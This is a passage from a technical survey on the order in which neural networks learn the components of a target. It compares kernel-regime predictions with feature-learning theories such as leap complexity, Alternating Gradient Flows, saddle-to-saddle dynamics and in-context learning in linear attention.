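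Whitening matters a lot because, when inputs vary unevenly, the first layer of a linear network initially turns toward $\Sigma_x\beta$, the target direction weighted by the input variances. A single gradient step adds this same direction to the kernel. The layer must then turn toward $\beta$ while the loss is falling. In a test on 1,000 photographs, the kernel kept turning for longer during learning when the inputs varied more unevenly. The final NTK still predicted the network better than the initial NTK did. On ordinary data, a single early measurement of the kernel may therefore miss changes that happen while the network is learning the parts of interest.

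### Two targets of the same degree

The clearest failure of the kernel theory involves products of inputs. Let the input have $d$ coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and compare the targets

$$x_1x_2x_3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 .$$

Both have degree three, and nothing in the network's starting weights singles out the three coordinates that matter.

Inputs made of random signs all have the same length, so the kernel of a wide, fully connected network depends only on the dot product of two inputs. Its eigenfunctions are products of coordinates, and all products of the same degree share an eigenvalue. There are $d(d-1)(d-2)/6$ products of degree three, or 161,700 when $d = 100$. The eigenvalues must add up to the average of $K(x,x)$, a fixed number, so the eigenvalue of each degree-three product is at most about $6/d^3$ of the total. A lazy network therefore takes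 at least on the order of $d^3$ units of time to learn $x_1x_2x_3$, whether or not the target also contains $x_1$ and $x_1x_2$.

A network that learns features learns $x_1x_2x_3$ much more easily when the target also contains $x_1$ and $x_1x_2$. Suppose the input weights of one neuron all start at about $1/\sqrt d$. The term $x_1x_2x_3$ gives $w_1$ a gradient proportional to $w_2w_3$, which is about $1/d$ at the start. The gradients it gives $w_2$ and $w_3$ are just as small, and the three weights have to grow together. When the target also contains the lower-degree terms, $x_1$ gives $w_1$ a gradient that doesn't depend on the other two weights. Once $w_1$ is large, $x_1x_2$ gives $w_2$ a gradient proportional to $w_1$, and after $w_2$ has grown, $x_1x_2x_3$ gives $w_3$ a gradient proportional to $w_1w_2$.

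Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turned this into a measure called the leap. Write $S_1, \dots, S_m$ for the sets of coordinates in the target's terms. Arrange the terms in the order that keeps the steps as small as possible, where the size of a step is the number of coordinates that a term introduces for the first time. The leap is the size of the largest step,

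$$\mathrm{Leap} = \min_{\text{orders}}\;\max_i\;\left|S_i \setminus (S_1\cup\dots\cup S_{i-1})\right| .$$

They conjecture that a feature-learning network needs about $d^{\max(\mathrm{Leap}-1,\,1)}$ steps, each on a fresh example. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the comparison is:

| Target | Degree | Leap | Examples a kernel needs | Examples a feature-learning network needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
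| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | 3 | $d^3$ | $d^2$ |
| $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | 2 | $d^3$ | $d$ |
| $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | 1 | $d^3$ | $d$ |

The kernel column is based on a theorem that any method that only reweights fixed features needs on the order of $d^D$ examples to bring the error on a degree-$D$ target below some fixed level. The theorem covers every kernel chosen before training, but not one that training has already aligned with the target.

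For the last column, Abbe and colleagues proved parts of the conjecture for Gaussian inputs. Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another on Gaussian data, take the place of the coordinates, and a degree-$k$ polynomial in one coordinate counts as $k$ new coordinates. Their first theorem concerns a single product of total degree $D \ge 2$. After about $d^{D-1}$ steps, neurons with suitable starting signs have large weights on the relevant coordinates, and their other weights have barely moved. If training stops more than a logarithmic factor earlier, no weight has moved noticeably. For two kinds of product, training the output weights afterwards brings the error below any chosen level. A second theorem covers a chain of terms, each containing the one before it and adding at least two new coordinates by this count. The first layer then needs about $d^{D-1}$ steps, where $D$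 is the largest leap.

These theorems assume a two-layer network with a smooth activation, trained on one fresh example at a time. They also assume modified training, in which the first layer trains alone, with a correction after each step to keep its weights bounded, and the output weights train afterwards. They do not cover the staircase $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, because its steps all have size one. The evidence for that case comes from *The merged-staircase property* (2022), an earlier paper on inputs made of random signs. It shows that a leap of one is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for a two-layer network to learn with a number of examples proportional to $d$.

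Ordinary training, with both layers trained together, behaved as the conjecture predicts in a simulation with $d = 100$ and 300 neurons. The target had four terms, the products of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 coordinates. The network learned them in that order, after roughly $d$, $d^3$, $d^3$ and $d^4$ steps, and the loss plateaued before each drop. The last term took about $10^8$ examples, while a kernel method would need on the order of $10^{28}$.

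The network in this simulation still learned low-degree terms before high-degree ones, as the kernel theory predicts. But the theory was wrong about how long each term took to learn, by a factor that grows steeply with degree.

### A test on Hermite polynomials

The strongest evidence that the kernel order survives feature learning comes from Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*. They began with an approximate formula for kernel eigenvalues on data that vary more in some directions than in others. The eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials, one for each principal direction of the data, and the eigenvalue of a product is

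$$\lambda = c_k\,\gamma_1^{k_1}\gamma_2^{k_2}\cdots\gamma_d^{k_d}, \qquad k = k_1 + \dots + k_d .$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is the variance in direction $i$, $k_i$ is the degree of the polynomial in that direction, and $c_k$ depends on the kernel and the total degree. In this theory, a function is "simple" if it has a low degree in directions of high variance, and these two criteria can conflict. In the main synthetic dataset, $\gamma_i$ is $(i+6)^{-1.7}$. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ were equal, a quadratic function of the first direction would have the same eigenvalue as a linear function of the 43rd, and the network should learn the quadratic function before a linear function of any later direction.

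Karkada and colleagues proved the formula for Gaussian data in two limiting cases and found that it works well for several kernels on photographs. It became less accurate as the data became less Gaussian, going from photographs to house numbers, handwritten digits, and finally a table of mushroom characteristics. For the kernels of ReLU networks, the formula also requires the data's variance to be spread over many directions.

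They then tested the order on networks that learn features. Each network had two hidden layers of 8,192 ReLU neurons and trained on batches of 1,024 fresh examples. Its target was a single Hermite product, scaled to size one. They counted the steps until a running average of the squared error fell to 0.1, then multiplied this count by the learning rate to get a training time. They repeated this for many targets, on synthetic Gaussian data and on photographs. To confirm that features were changing, they checked in smaller runs that the first-layer weights had concentrated on the directions the target used.

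In the rich regime, training time scaled closely as $\lambda^{-1/2}$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. It scaled as $\lambda^{-1}$ in the lazy regime, as the kernel theory requires, and roughly as $\lambda^{-0.4}$ in an extremely rich setting. A polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller than another's therefore takes 100 times as long to learn in the lazy regime, 10 times as long in the rich regime and about 6 times as long in the extremely rich one. The order of learning is the same in all three. Changing the depth, width, learning rate, batch size or input variances did not alter the rich regime's exponent of $-1/2$. Karkada and colleagues suspect that the exponent of $-0.4$ would change with other settings.

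The evidence for the match is a plot of training time against eigenvalue over a wide range, so it is most convincing for polynomials with very different eigenvalues. Most checks on the settings used a single run each, although repeated runs of the main experiments varied very little.

The small-weight linear theory also predicts the exponent of one half for the linear targets in this test. A linear target of size one on an input with variance $v$ has coefficient $1/\sqrt v$, so its covariance with the input is $\sqrt v$. The half-time of the two-layer linear network is therefore proportional to $1/\sqrt v$, apart from a logarithm, while the lazy half-time is proportional to $1/v$. For these targets, the two theories predict the same order but different exponents.

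The theorem on single products also fits. In its setting, the step size times the number of steps grows by a factor of about $\sqrt d$ for each extra degree, and $\lambda^{-1/2}$ grows by the same factor on isotropic data with fixed total variance.

This agreement depends heavily on the design of the test. All targets had the same size, so the coefficient could not reverse the order as it did in the two-input example. Each network was given only one polynomial, so learning one part could not help it learn another, the effect that makes a staircase easy. When the target is a single product, the leap equals the degree, so on isotropic data the leap theory predicts the same order as the kernel theory. The test therefore supports the kernel order for isolated parts of equal size, compared across separate runs. Cao and colleagues saw low degrees come first within a single run, but their network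 was very wide and may have stayed close to the lazy regime.

Work in physics gives weaker, indirect support. Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, used Adam to train small networks to satisfy a symmetry equation that has infinitely many solutions. They supplied the physically correct function's behaviour near one end of the interval and its value at one other point, and the networks came within a few per cent of that function in a wide range of physical theories. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to spectral bias, since the correct functions are unusually smooth. The kernel theory would lead one to expect a preference for smooth solutions at the end of training, but they did not measure learning order.

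### When to expect the kernel order

The kernel order should hold when the target's parts have well-separated eigenvalues, are similar in size, and involve different coordinates. For linear parts learned from small, balanced weights, the learning time of part $i$ is roughly proportional to $1/(m_i\sqrt{\lambda_i})$, where $m_i$ is its size and $\lambda_i$ its kernel eigenvalue. If part 2 has a smaller eigenvalue than part 1, it is learned first when $m_2/m_1$ is greater than roughly $\sqrt{\lambda_1/\lambda_2}$.

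In the two-input example, this means the second part must be more than twice as large as the first for the order to reverse. It is five times as large, so the order reversed. The Hermite results make it plausible that a similar rule holds for nonlinear parts, but testing this would require varying the sizes of those parts.

A plain staircase such as $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ should also keep the kernel order, though the kernel theory badly overestimates how long the later terms take. The order itself should fail when a target combines a staircase with an isolated product of slightly lower degree. An example is

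$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4 + x_5x_6x_7 .$$

The kernel theory predicts that a network learns $x_5x_6x_7$ before $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, because its degree is three rather than four. With 100 coordinates, their kernel eigenvalues differ by a factor on the order of 100. A feature-learning network should learn them in the opposite order. Each term of the staircase adds only one new coordinate, so the network should learn $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ in a number of steps proportional to $d$. It has to learn all three coordinates of $x_5x_6x_7$ at once, which should take about $d^2$ steps. No theorem described here covers this exact target, but a small network would be enough to test the two predictions.

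## Does the order survive nonlinear activations and ordinary starting weights?

A linear network with small starting weights learns the strongest mode first. With nonlinear neurons, the target no longer splits into modes that each follow their own equation, so predicting the order requires working out which feature each neuron will pick up and when that neuron will start to affect the output. Kunin and colleagues introduced Alternating Gradient Flows (AGF), a procedure that does this for two-layer networks whose weights start very close to zero.

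### How Alternating Gradient Flows works

AGF divides the neurons into two groups. Dormant neurons have weights so small that they barely affect the output, while active neurons have grown large enough to matter. Every neuron starts dormant. What drives a dormant neuron is its utility,

$$U(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[f_\theta(x)\, r(x)\right],$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the neuron's own contribution to the output and $r(x)$ is the target minus the output of the active neurons. The utility is high when the neuron's contribution matches what the network still gets wrong. The procedure repeats these steps:

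1. Each dormant neuron turns its weights in the direction that raises its utility.
2. AGF adds up each dormant neuron's utility over time, and the first neuron to reach its threshold becomes active.
3. The active neurons adjust together until they can't reduce the loss any further. (Occasionally one of them shrinks and becomes dormant again.)
4. AGF recomputes the error $r(x)$, which changes the utility of every neuron that is still dormant.

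The loss stays flat during the first two steps and drops during the third.

Treating these steps as separate is reasonable when the weights start small, because neurons then mostly change direction before they grow, as in silent alignment. Meanwhile, the error stays nearly constant, so the dormant neurons don't influence one another.

The threshold in step 2 depends on the neuron's starting size $\|\theta(0)\|$ and on how many of its weights multiply one another. A linear neuron multiplies an input weight by an output weight, and its threshold is $-\ln\|\theta(0)\|$. A neuron that squares its input multiplies three weights, and its threshold is $1/\|\theta(0)\| - 1$. For starting sizes of 0.001 and 0.002, the thresholds are 6.9 and 6.2 if the neurons are linear, and 999 and 499 if they square their inputs. Doubling the starting size shortens the wait by a tenth in the linear case and by half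 in the quadratic case, so chance differences between starting weights matter far more for quadratic neurons.

Kunin and colleagues proved that, for linear networks with one path per input, AGF matches gradient flow in the limit as the starting weights go to zero. It is not yet known whether this holds more generally. They conjecture that fully connected linear networks add one mode at a time even when the inputs vary along directions other than the task's own, a case the exact solution could not handle. Their simulations agree with the conjecture.

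### A test on modular addition

The strongest test in a nonlinear network uses addition modulo $p = 20$, as on a 20-hour clock. The encoding represents the number $a$ by shifting a template, a list of 20 numbers, by $a$ places, wrapping around at the end. The network receives the shifted templates for $a$ and $b$ and must output the template shifted by $a + b$. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of both inputs and squares it.

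Any template is a sum of waves. Kunin and colleagues built theirs from three, with 1, 3 and 5 cycles per turn and strengths (Fourier coefficients) of 10, 5 and 2.5. They proved that a neuron's maximum utility is proportional to $c^3$, where $c$ is the strength of the strongest wave the network has not yet learned. The strength is cubed because it enters once through each of the two inputs and once through the target. The utility has no other local maximum, so almost every dormant neuron turns towards the strongest wave. Once a group of neurons has fitted that wave, the utility keeps the same form with that frequency removed, and the remaining neurons turn towards the next strongest wave.

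The theory gives the size of each drop in loss exactly. For the waiting times it gives only lower bounds, which assume that neurons turn instantly:

| Strength of the wave | Drop in loss | Share of the total | Minimum wait (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.00 | 76% | 1 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 19% | 8 |
| 2.5 | 0.31 | 5% | 64 |

The last column assumes that the largest dormant neuron is the same size at the start of every wait, but dormant neurons may grow during earlier stages, which would shorten the later waits. Even so, strength has a much larger effect here than in a two-layer linear network, where halving the strength roughly doubles the learning time.

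A network with 18 neurons learned the three waves in the predicted order, and a numerical run of AGF from the same starting weights closely followed the real training. The neurons ended up in groups, each tuned to a single frequency. The theorem requires at least $3p = 60$ neurons and assumes that a whole group becomes active at once, so the prediction held outside its proven range. (The theory needs six neurons to fit one wave as well as possible, and 18 is exactly six for each wave.)

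The kernel theory predicts the same order, so the order alone does not show what causes it. In a lazy version of this network, the kernel eigenvalue for a wave of strength $c$ is proportional to $c^4$, because a wave that is strong in the template is strong in both inputs. The half-times would be in the ratio 1 : 16 : 256. The staircase and the match in timing support AGF over the kernel theory.

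A small change to the task would make the orders differ. Suppose the inputs and the output used different templates, with wave A at strength 2 in the inputs and 1 in the output, and wave B at strength 1 in the inputs and 8 in the output. The utility is proportional to the squared input strength times the output strength, or 4 for A and 8 for B, so B should come first. The kernel eigenvalues are proportional to 16 for A and 1 for B, so a lazy network should learn A first.

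The rule also predicts no order for the most common version of the task. Most earlier work encodes the number $a$ as a list of zeros with a single one in position $a$ (one-hot encoding). This list is also a template, and its Fourier coefficients all have size 1, so all frequencies have equal strength. The starting weights must then determine the order, so predicting it would require knowing them as well as the data and the architecture.

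### Why training pauses

AGF describes what happens on each plateau. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) explains why the plateaus exist by comparing a wide network with narrower ones. The explanation covers layers that sum the outputs of interchangeable units, such as neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads. In this paper, a function is "simple" if the architecture can express it with few units.

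Suppose a network with one neuron has reached its best possible fit, and its output weight is 3. A wide network computes the same function if two of its neurons have the same input weights as the original, their output weights are 1 and 2, and all other neurons are set to zero. Its gradients are equal or proportional to those of the narrow network, so they are also zero, and gradient flow would never leave this point. But a wide network can usually fit the data better than one neuron can. Some small change to its weights then lowers the loss, which makes the point a saddle. A wide network therefore has saddles that come from every narrower network of the same type.

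The interchangeable units also provide paths between these saddles. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. A neuron whose weights are all zero stays at zero, and in ReLU networks, proportional weights stay proportional. A network with 50 neurons can therefore train exactly as if it had only two, following a path from a one-unit saddle to a two-unit saddle. Each move from one saddle to the next produces one step of the staircase.

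This fixes how many units are in use at each stage, but not which function they compute. A linear network with ten modes has 252 saddles with five modes learned, one for each choice of five. Zhang and colleagues consider it an open problem which of these saddles training approaches. If the conjecture of Kunin and colleagues is correct, training in two-layer linear networks approaches the saddle with the best fit at each stage.

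### Stages from the data and stages from chance

Random starting weights never lie exactly on one of these paths, so the network stays near a path only if some units or directions grow much sooner than the rest. Zhang and colleagues found that the reason for this early growth depends on how a unit's output varies with its input weights.

When the output is linear in those weights, each direction grows exponentially at a rate equal to its strength in the data, so stronger directions outgrow weaker ones in all units at once. When the output is quadratic in those weights, a unit's growth rate increases with its size, so the unit that happens to start largest outgrows the others.

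A pair of one-variable equations shows the contrast. Take two units that start at 0.002 and 0.001. Under $dv/dt = v$, both grow by the same factor, so when the larger one reaches 1, the smaller one is at 0.5. Under $dv/dt = v^2$, the solution is

$$v(t) = \frac{1}{1/v(0) - t}.$$

When the larger unit reaches 1 at time 499, the smaller one has only reached 0.002. Zhang and colleagues argue that in the full quadratic equations, too, all the other units are still about as small as they were at the start when one unit has grown to order one.

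They tested this explanation by changing the data and the width for a linear network and a linear self-attention layer, whose output is quadratic in two of its sets of weights. When all the modes had equal strength, the linear network kept only its first plateau and then learned everything together. The attention layer's plateaus became shorter but did not disappear. Adding neurons barely changed the linear network's loss curve, whereas adding heads shortened the attention layer's plateaus. With more random draws, the largest starting sizes lie closer together, so the leading unit has a smaller head start.

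A staircase in the loss is poor evidence that the data determined the learning order. In the quadratic case, a network can learn equally strong features one by one, in an order that may change with the starting weights. Repeating the run from several random starts would reveal this, since an order set by the data should stay the same.

### How the order blurs

Even in the linear case, the stages are distinct only if the strengths are well separated. Let the weights start at size $\epsilon$, and let the two strongest modes have strengths $s_1$ and $s_2$. Early in training, the weights along mode $k$ have size about $\epsilon e^{s_k t}$. The strongest mode's weights reach order one at time $\ln(1/\epsilon)/s_1$. At that time the second mode's weights have size

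$$\epsilon \cdot e^{s_2\ln(1/\epsilon)/s_1} = \epsilon^{\,1 - s_2/s_1}.$$

For $\epsilon = 0.001$, this is about 0.03 if the second mode is half as strong as the first, and 0.5 if it is 90 per cent as strong. In the second case, the network is already well into learning the second mode when the first one arrives. Smaller starting weights reduce this value very slowly. At a ratio of 0.9, the weights would have to shrink from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-15}$ to bring it down from 0.5 to 0.03.

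By the same formula, the second mode reaches order one first only if its weights happen to start larger than the first mode's by a factor of about $\epsilon^{-(1-s_2/s_1)}$. At $\epsilon = 0.001$, that factor is 32 when the ratio of strengths is 0.5, but only 2 when it is 0.9. The starting size that matters combines all the neurons' weights along a mode, so the differences average out in wide networks. For independent normally distributed weights, the weaker mode starts at least twice as large in roughly one run in five with two hidden neurons, and almost never with a hundred.

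### Starting weights of ordinary size

These calculations assume weights much smaller than practitioners use. In PyTorch, a widely used software library, a layer with 784 inputs starts with weights of typical size 0.02 by default. The exact equations for a linear network show what this does to the order. Take 1,000 hidden neurons, whitened inputs, and two modes of strength 1 and 0.5, and ignore interference between the modes. Each mode then follows

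$$\frac{du}{dt} = \sqrt{k^2 + 4u^2}\,(s - u), \qquad u(0) \approx 0,$$

where $k$ is the total of the squared starting weights along that mode in both layers. This has the same form as the earlier equation for unbalanced layers, with $k$ in place of the imbalance $\delta$. If both layers have weights of the same typical size, the half-learning times are:

| Typical starting weight | $k$ | Strength 1 | Strength 0.5 |
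|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | $2\times10^{-9}$ | 10.7 | 20.7 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.002 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

With starting weights of ordinary size, the network still learns the stronger mode first, but the weaker one takes only 15 per cent longer, compared with 94 per cent longer at $10^{-6}$. Learning time now depends little on the target, which is close to the lazy case, where whitened modes all take the same time. Width contributes because $k$ grows with the number of neurons, so a narrower network with the same typical weights would keep more of the order.

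Simulations by Zhang and colleagues agree with this account. As they increased the scale of the random starting weights, the plateaus became shorter and the training path passed farther from the saddles. At intermediate scales, the plateaus were less distinct, but the networks still learned functions of roughly increasing complexity, measured by the number of units needed. Zhang and colleagues expect the stages to disappear when the random weights are large.

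As with unbalanced layers, the effect of the starting weights depends on more than their size. In one experiment, a linear network started with large weights of low rank, meaning that its weight matrices contained only a few modes, plus a small random perturbation. The loss fell exponentially at first, then went through plateaus and S-shaped drops. The large starting weights produced this staircase because the network began close to one of the paths between saddles, even though it was far from any saddle.

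When the starting weights already contained as many modes as the task required, the loss fell exponentially with no plateau. The network still ended with the low-rank weights typical of feature learning, so an exponential loss curve is not enough to show that a network trained lazily.

The distance between the starting weights and the nearest simple path may be a better guide than the size of those weights. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this distance determines how strongly a network learns features, but they have not shown how small it must be.

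### Activation functions that break the pattern

The paths between saddles exist only if the nonlinearity preserves certain relations between weights, and the common tanh function does not. Tanh is an S-shaped function that is almost a straight line near zero, so a tanh network behaves like a linear one while its weights are tiny, and all its neurons turn towards the strongest direction. In a linear network, they would continue to act like one unit as they grew. But doubling the input of a tanh neuron doesn't double its output, so once the weights are large, neurons with proportional weights no longer compute multiples of the same function and need not keep acting as one unit.

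Zhang and colleagues trained a tanh network on a target made from two tanh neurons. The network developed the expected single direction before the first drop in loss, but their theory no longer predicted its behaviour after that. The same happened with a sine activation. A network with the activation x tanh(x) learned in clear stages, because this function is quadratic near zero and one neuron can grow ahead of the others.

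Kunin and colleagues' set-up allows tanh, since it only requires the activation to be zero at zero, but none of their four main settings uses it. They also note that loss curves in practice often have no visible steps. Many small steps may be overlapping, in which case AGF could still describe the underlying process, but testing this would require measuring the parts separately.

ReLU is more favourable because doubling a neuron's positive input doubles its output. Zhang and colleagues trained two-layer linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 neurons to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. They used small random batches instead of gradient flow, and starting weights of typical size $10^{-6}$. The loss dropped twice in both types of network, and each drop coincided with one more direction growing in the first layer's weights.

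The strength that governs the second plateau in the linear network was 5.21 for the digits 0 and 8, 3.90 for 0 and 1, 3.26 for 5 and 7, and 1.38 for 3 and 5. The plateau lengths roughly matched these strengths, with longer plateaus for harder pairs. The data therefore partly predicted the timing on real images, including for a nonlinear network. But the starting weights were about 20,000 times smaller than PyTorch's default, and there were only two parts to order.

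### Deeper networks

The inherited saddles and the paths between them exist at any depth, but the analysis of which path training takes covers only two-layer networks, and even there the argument about later stages is heuristic. Zhang and colleagues observed stages in three-layer linear, convolutional and ReLU networks, which suggests the mechanism also applies to deeper networks. With more than two layers, there is also the question of which layer recruits the next unit.

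*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) analyses the first stage for ReLU networks of any depth. Near the origin, the loss depends almost linearly on the network's output, and multiplying all the weights by $\lambda$ multiplies the output of an $L$-layer network by $\lambda^L$. As in AGF, the weights first settle on a direction and then grow rapidly along it. These escape directions differ in speed, and the theorem describes the fastest one.

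In this direction, the later layers are close to rank one, so nearly all their activity lies along a single line. The share of a layer's squared singular values outside the largest is at most

$$\frac{8c}{\sqrt{\ell} - c}$$

in layer $\ell$, where $c$ depends on the data and the escape speed. This bound is weak for practical depths. Even if $c = 1$, it falls below 100 per cent only after layer 81. The actual effect can be much stronger than the bound. In a six-layer network trained on handwritten digits from small weights, one singular value dominated every layer after the first escape, most clearly in layers 4 to 6, and a second one appeared towards the end of training.

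The early layers can behave differently. Bantzis and colleagues placed eight points evenly around a circle and gave them alternating targets of $+1$ and $-1$. In a three-layer network, the fastest escape with rank-one weights in every layer has speed $\sqrt2 - 1 \approx 0.414$. A first layer of rank two, followed by layers of rank one, gives a speed of 0.5. In their experiments, wider networks were more likely to find the faster direction. Counting the directions in the first layer would therefore overstate how many stages the network had completed. Bantzis and colleagues propose measuring simplicity by the width of the narrowest point the function has to pass through, which would still count the first escape as one.

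Their theorem doesn't guarantee that training takes the fastest direction. Finding that direction is computationally hard in the worst case, even for shallow networks, and may require exponentially many neurons. They leave the later stages as a conjecture. They also found that the plateaus were more distinct with six layers than with four, so small starting weights alone may not separate the stages in a ReLU network.

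### ReLU networks as switched linear networks

Another approach applies the exact linear solution to one piece of a ReLU network at a time. The network is linear on a given example as long as the same neurons have positive total input. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) replaces ReLU networks with gated linear networks, in which switches open different linear paths for different examples. If the switches match the ReLU network's behaviour, both networks give the same output throughout training.

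Their first task has four examples with three inputs each:

| Target | Examples |
|---|---|
| Positive | $(1, 1, \Delta)$ and $(-1, -1, \Delta)$ |
| Negative | $(1, -1, -\Delta)$ and $(-1, 1, -\Delta)$ |

The first two inputs form the XOR problem, which no linear rule can solve. The third input alone gives the right answer whenever $\Delta > 0$. If "simple" means linear, a bias towards simplicity would lead the network to use the third input.

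Jarvis and colleagues compared two gated networks. One has a path for the positive examples and a path for the negative ones, while the other has a separate path for each example. The linear theory's rule about strength predicts which is faster. On a path shared by both positive examples, the first two inputs cancel, leaving a strength of $\Delta/2$ when averaged over all four examples. A path for a single example keeps all three inputs, with a strength of $\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}/4$. The shared paths are stronger only if

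$$\frac{\Delta}{2} > \frac{\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}}{4}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \Delta > \sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82 .$$

In simulations, a ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons and very small starting weights closely followed whichever gated network learned faster, and it switched between them at about this value. When $\Delta$ was 0.5, a linear rule was available, but the network took the nonlinear route, as predicted, because it was quicker to learn. The strength rule therefore still held in this task with a nonlinear activation, even though the network did not always learn linear rules first.

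The method works only if the linear solution's assumptions about input directions and alignment hold on each path and the switches are right. Researchers can copy the switches from a trained ReLU network, but that only explains a run that has already happened. To forecast a run, they have to list plausible sets of switches in advance and calculate which is fastest. The forecast will be wrong if the list omits a faster set. With four examples, two candidate sets were enough.

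A larger task shows why it can be hard to guess which paths a network will develop. The network received an object and one of three contexts, and had to output properties of the object, some of which applied only in a particular context. The gated network that matched it had four paths, three of them context-specific. Each context-specific path was open in two contexts and contributed to the outputs for all three. This differs from the natural guess of one path for the shared properties and one for each context. The paths produced errors that other paths learned to cancel. Jarvis and colleagues attribute this reuse to speed, because a path that is open for more examples learns faster, and they report that adding contexts or layers strengthened the reuse. The network never learned the contexts separately, so a forecast of which context it would learn first would not have described its learning.

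## Do transformers learn controlled tasks in the predicted order?

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, such as words, each represented by a list of numbers. Components called attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query from the current token, and a key and a value from every token available to it. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score for each position. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. A layer runs several heads in parallel and adds their outputs.

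The query, key and value weights multiply one another, so attention resembles the deep linear networks of earlier sections, except that it includes a nonlinear softmax. In a controlled task, researchers know the parts of the target beforehand, so they can check the order in which a transformer learns them.

### Regression from examples in the input

*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studies the case closest to a linear network. Each training sequence contains $N$ solved examples $(x_n, y_n)$ and a new input $x_q$. Every answer in a sequence is $y_n = w\cdot x_n$, where $w$ is a random vector chosen separately for each sequence. The network has to predict $w\cdot x_q$. Because $w$ changes between sequences, the network can't store it in its weights. It must learn a procedure for working out the answer from the examples, which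 is called in-context learning.

Zhang and colleagues removed the softmax and started many of the weights at zero, where they stay. If each head has one key direction $k_i$, one query direction $q_i$ and one value weight $v_i$, the prediction becomes

$$\hat y = \sum_i v_i\,(\beta\cdot k_i)(q_i\cdot x_q), \qquad \beta = \frac1N\sum_n y_n x_n .$$

The output depends on $w$ only through $\beta$, the correlation between inputs and answers in the examples. The task divides naturally into the principal components of the inputs, uncorrelated directions with variances $\lambda_1 > \lambda_2 > \dots$ (the eigenvalues of the input covariance). In a long sequence, component $d$ of $\beta$ is $\lambda_d w_d$. A head recovers $w_d$ if its key and query both point along component $d$ and its three weights multiply to $1/\lambda_d$.

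The order follows from the utility of a dormant head (the average product of its output and the remaining error). At the start of training, the error is the whole target, $w\cdot x_q$. For a head pointing along component $d$, the utility is therefore

$$v\,\|k\|\,\|q\|\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\lambda_d w_d\, x_{q,d}\cdot w_d\, x_{q,d}\right] = v\,\|k\|\,\|q\|\,\lambda_d^2 .$$

One factor of $\lambda_d$ comes from the examples and the other from the new input. Kunin and colleagues derived the same rule by applying Alternating Gradient Flows to attention heads. Each head aligns with the largest-eigenvalue component that the network has not yet learned.

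When the three weights start small and equal in size, each grows according to $dv/dt = \lambda^2 v^2$, and the delay before the head has a noticeable effect is about $1/(\lambda^2 v_0)$, where $v_0$ is the starting size. For eigenvalues 2 and 1 and a starting size of 0.01, the delays are 25 and 100, a ratio of four. In a two-layer linear network, the delays for modes of strength 2 and 1 would differ by a factor of roughly two.

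The second wait is four times as long as the first only if the leading head is equally large at the start of both. Suppose instead that two heads start at 0.01 and 0.008. When the first head finishes at time 25, the second may have grown to 0.04, because it was also growing along the strongest component. If it then turned instantly to the second component, it would need only another 25 units of time. The squared-eigenvalue rule therefore predicts the order much more reliably than it predicts the waiting times.

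Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with four components, four heads and 31 examples per sequence. Their formula for the loss gives these drops:

| Eigenvalue | Drop in loss | Wait, if heads start equal (relative) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 16 |

They trained the network by gradient descent from six small random initializations. The loss began at 1 and fell in four steps, with plateaus at the predicted levels. Because the drops have different sizes, these levels identify the order in which the network learned the components. If it had learned the second component first, for example, the loss would have plateaued at 0.74 instead of 0.64. Later plateaus lasted longer, as the theory predicts, but the times of the later drops varied more between runs. The experiment confirmed the order and the size of each drop, but the timing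 only approximately.

The kernel theory predicts the same order. With many heads and a lazy network, the kernel eigenvalue for component $d$ is proportional to $\lambda_d^3$, so input variances of 2 and 1 give half-times in the ratio 1 to 8. The order is therefore not evidence against lazy training here, although the plateaus are. Giving the entries of $w$ different variances would separate the two theories. If $w_d$ has variance $\omega_d$, the utility becomes $\lambda_d^2\omega_d$ and the kernel eigenvalue becomes proportional to $\lambda_d^3\omega_d$. With input variances of 2 and 1 and $w$ variances of 1 and 6, the utilities are 4 and 6, so a network with small starting weights should learn the second component first. The kernel eigenvalues are in the ratio 8 to 6, so a lazy network should learn the first component first.

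### How much depends on the simplifications

The stages depend on whether each head's key and query matrices are separate or merged into one matrix. Many theoretical papers merge them. With enough heads, both versions can compute the same functions, and training leads them to the same final solution. But Zhang and colleagues showed that the merged network learns everything in a single drop in loss. It is equivalent to a two-layer linear network whose inputs are the products of entries of $\beta$ and $x_q$. This network has one output, so its input-output correlations have only one mode to learn.

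Real transformers keep the key and query matrices separate, and each head has several key and query directions that share value weights. In the model, a head's $R$ directions share a single value weight. Once that weight has grown for the first component, it speeds up learning along the other directions. In simulations with eight components and $R = 4$, the loss had clear plateaus only before the network learned the first and fifth components. It learned the others after brief pauses or none, so counting plateaus would have given two stages instead of eight.

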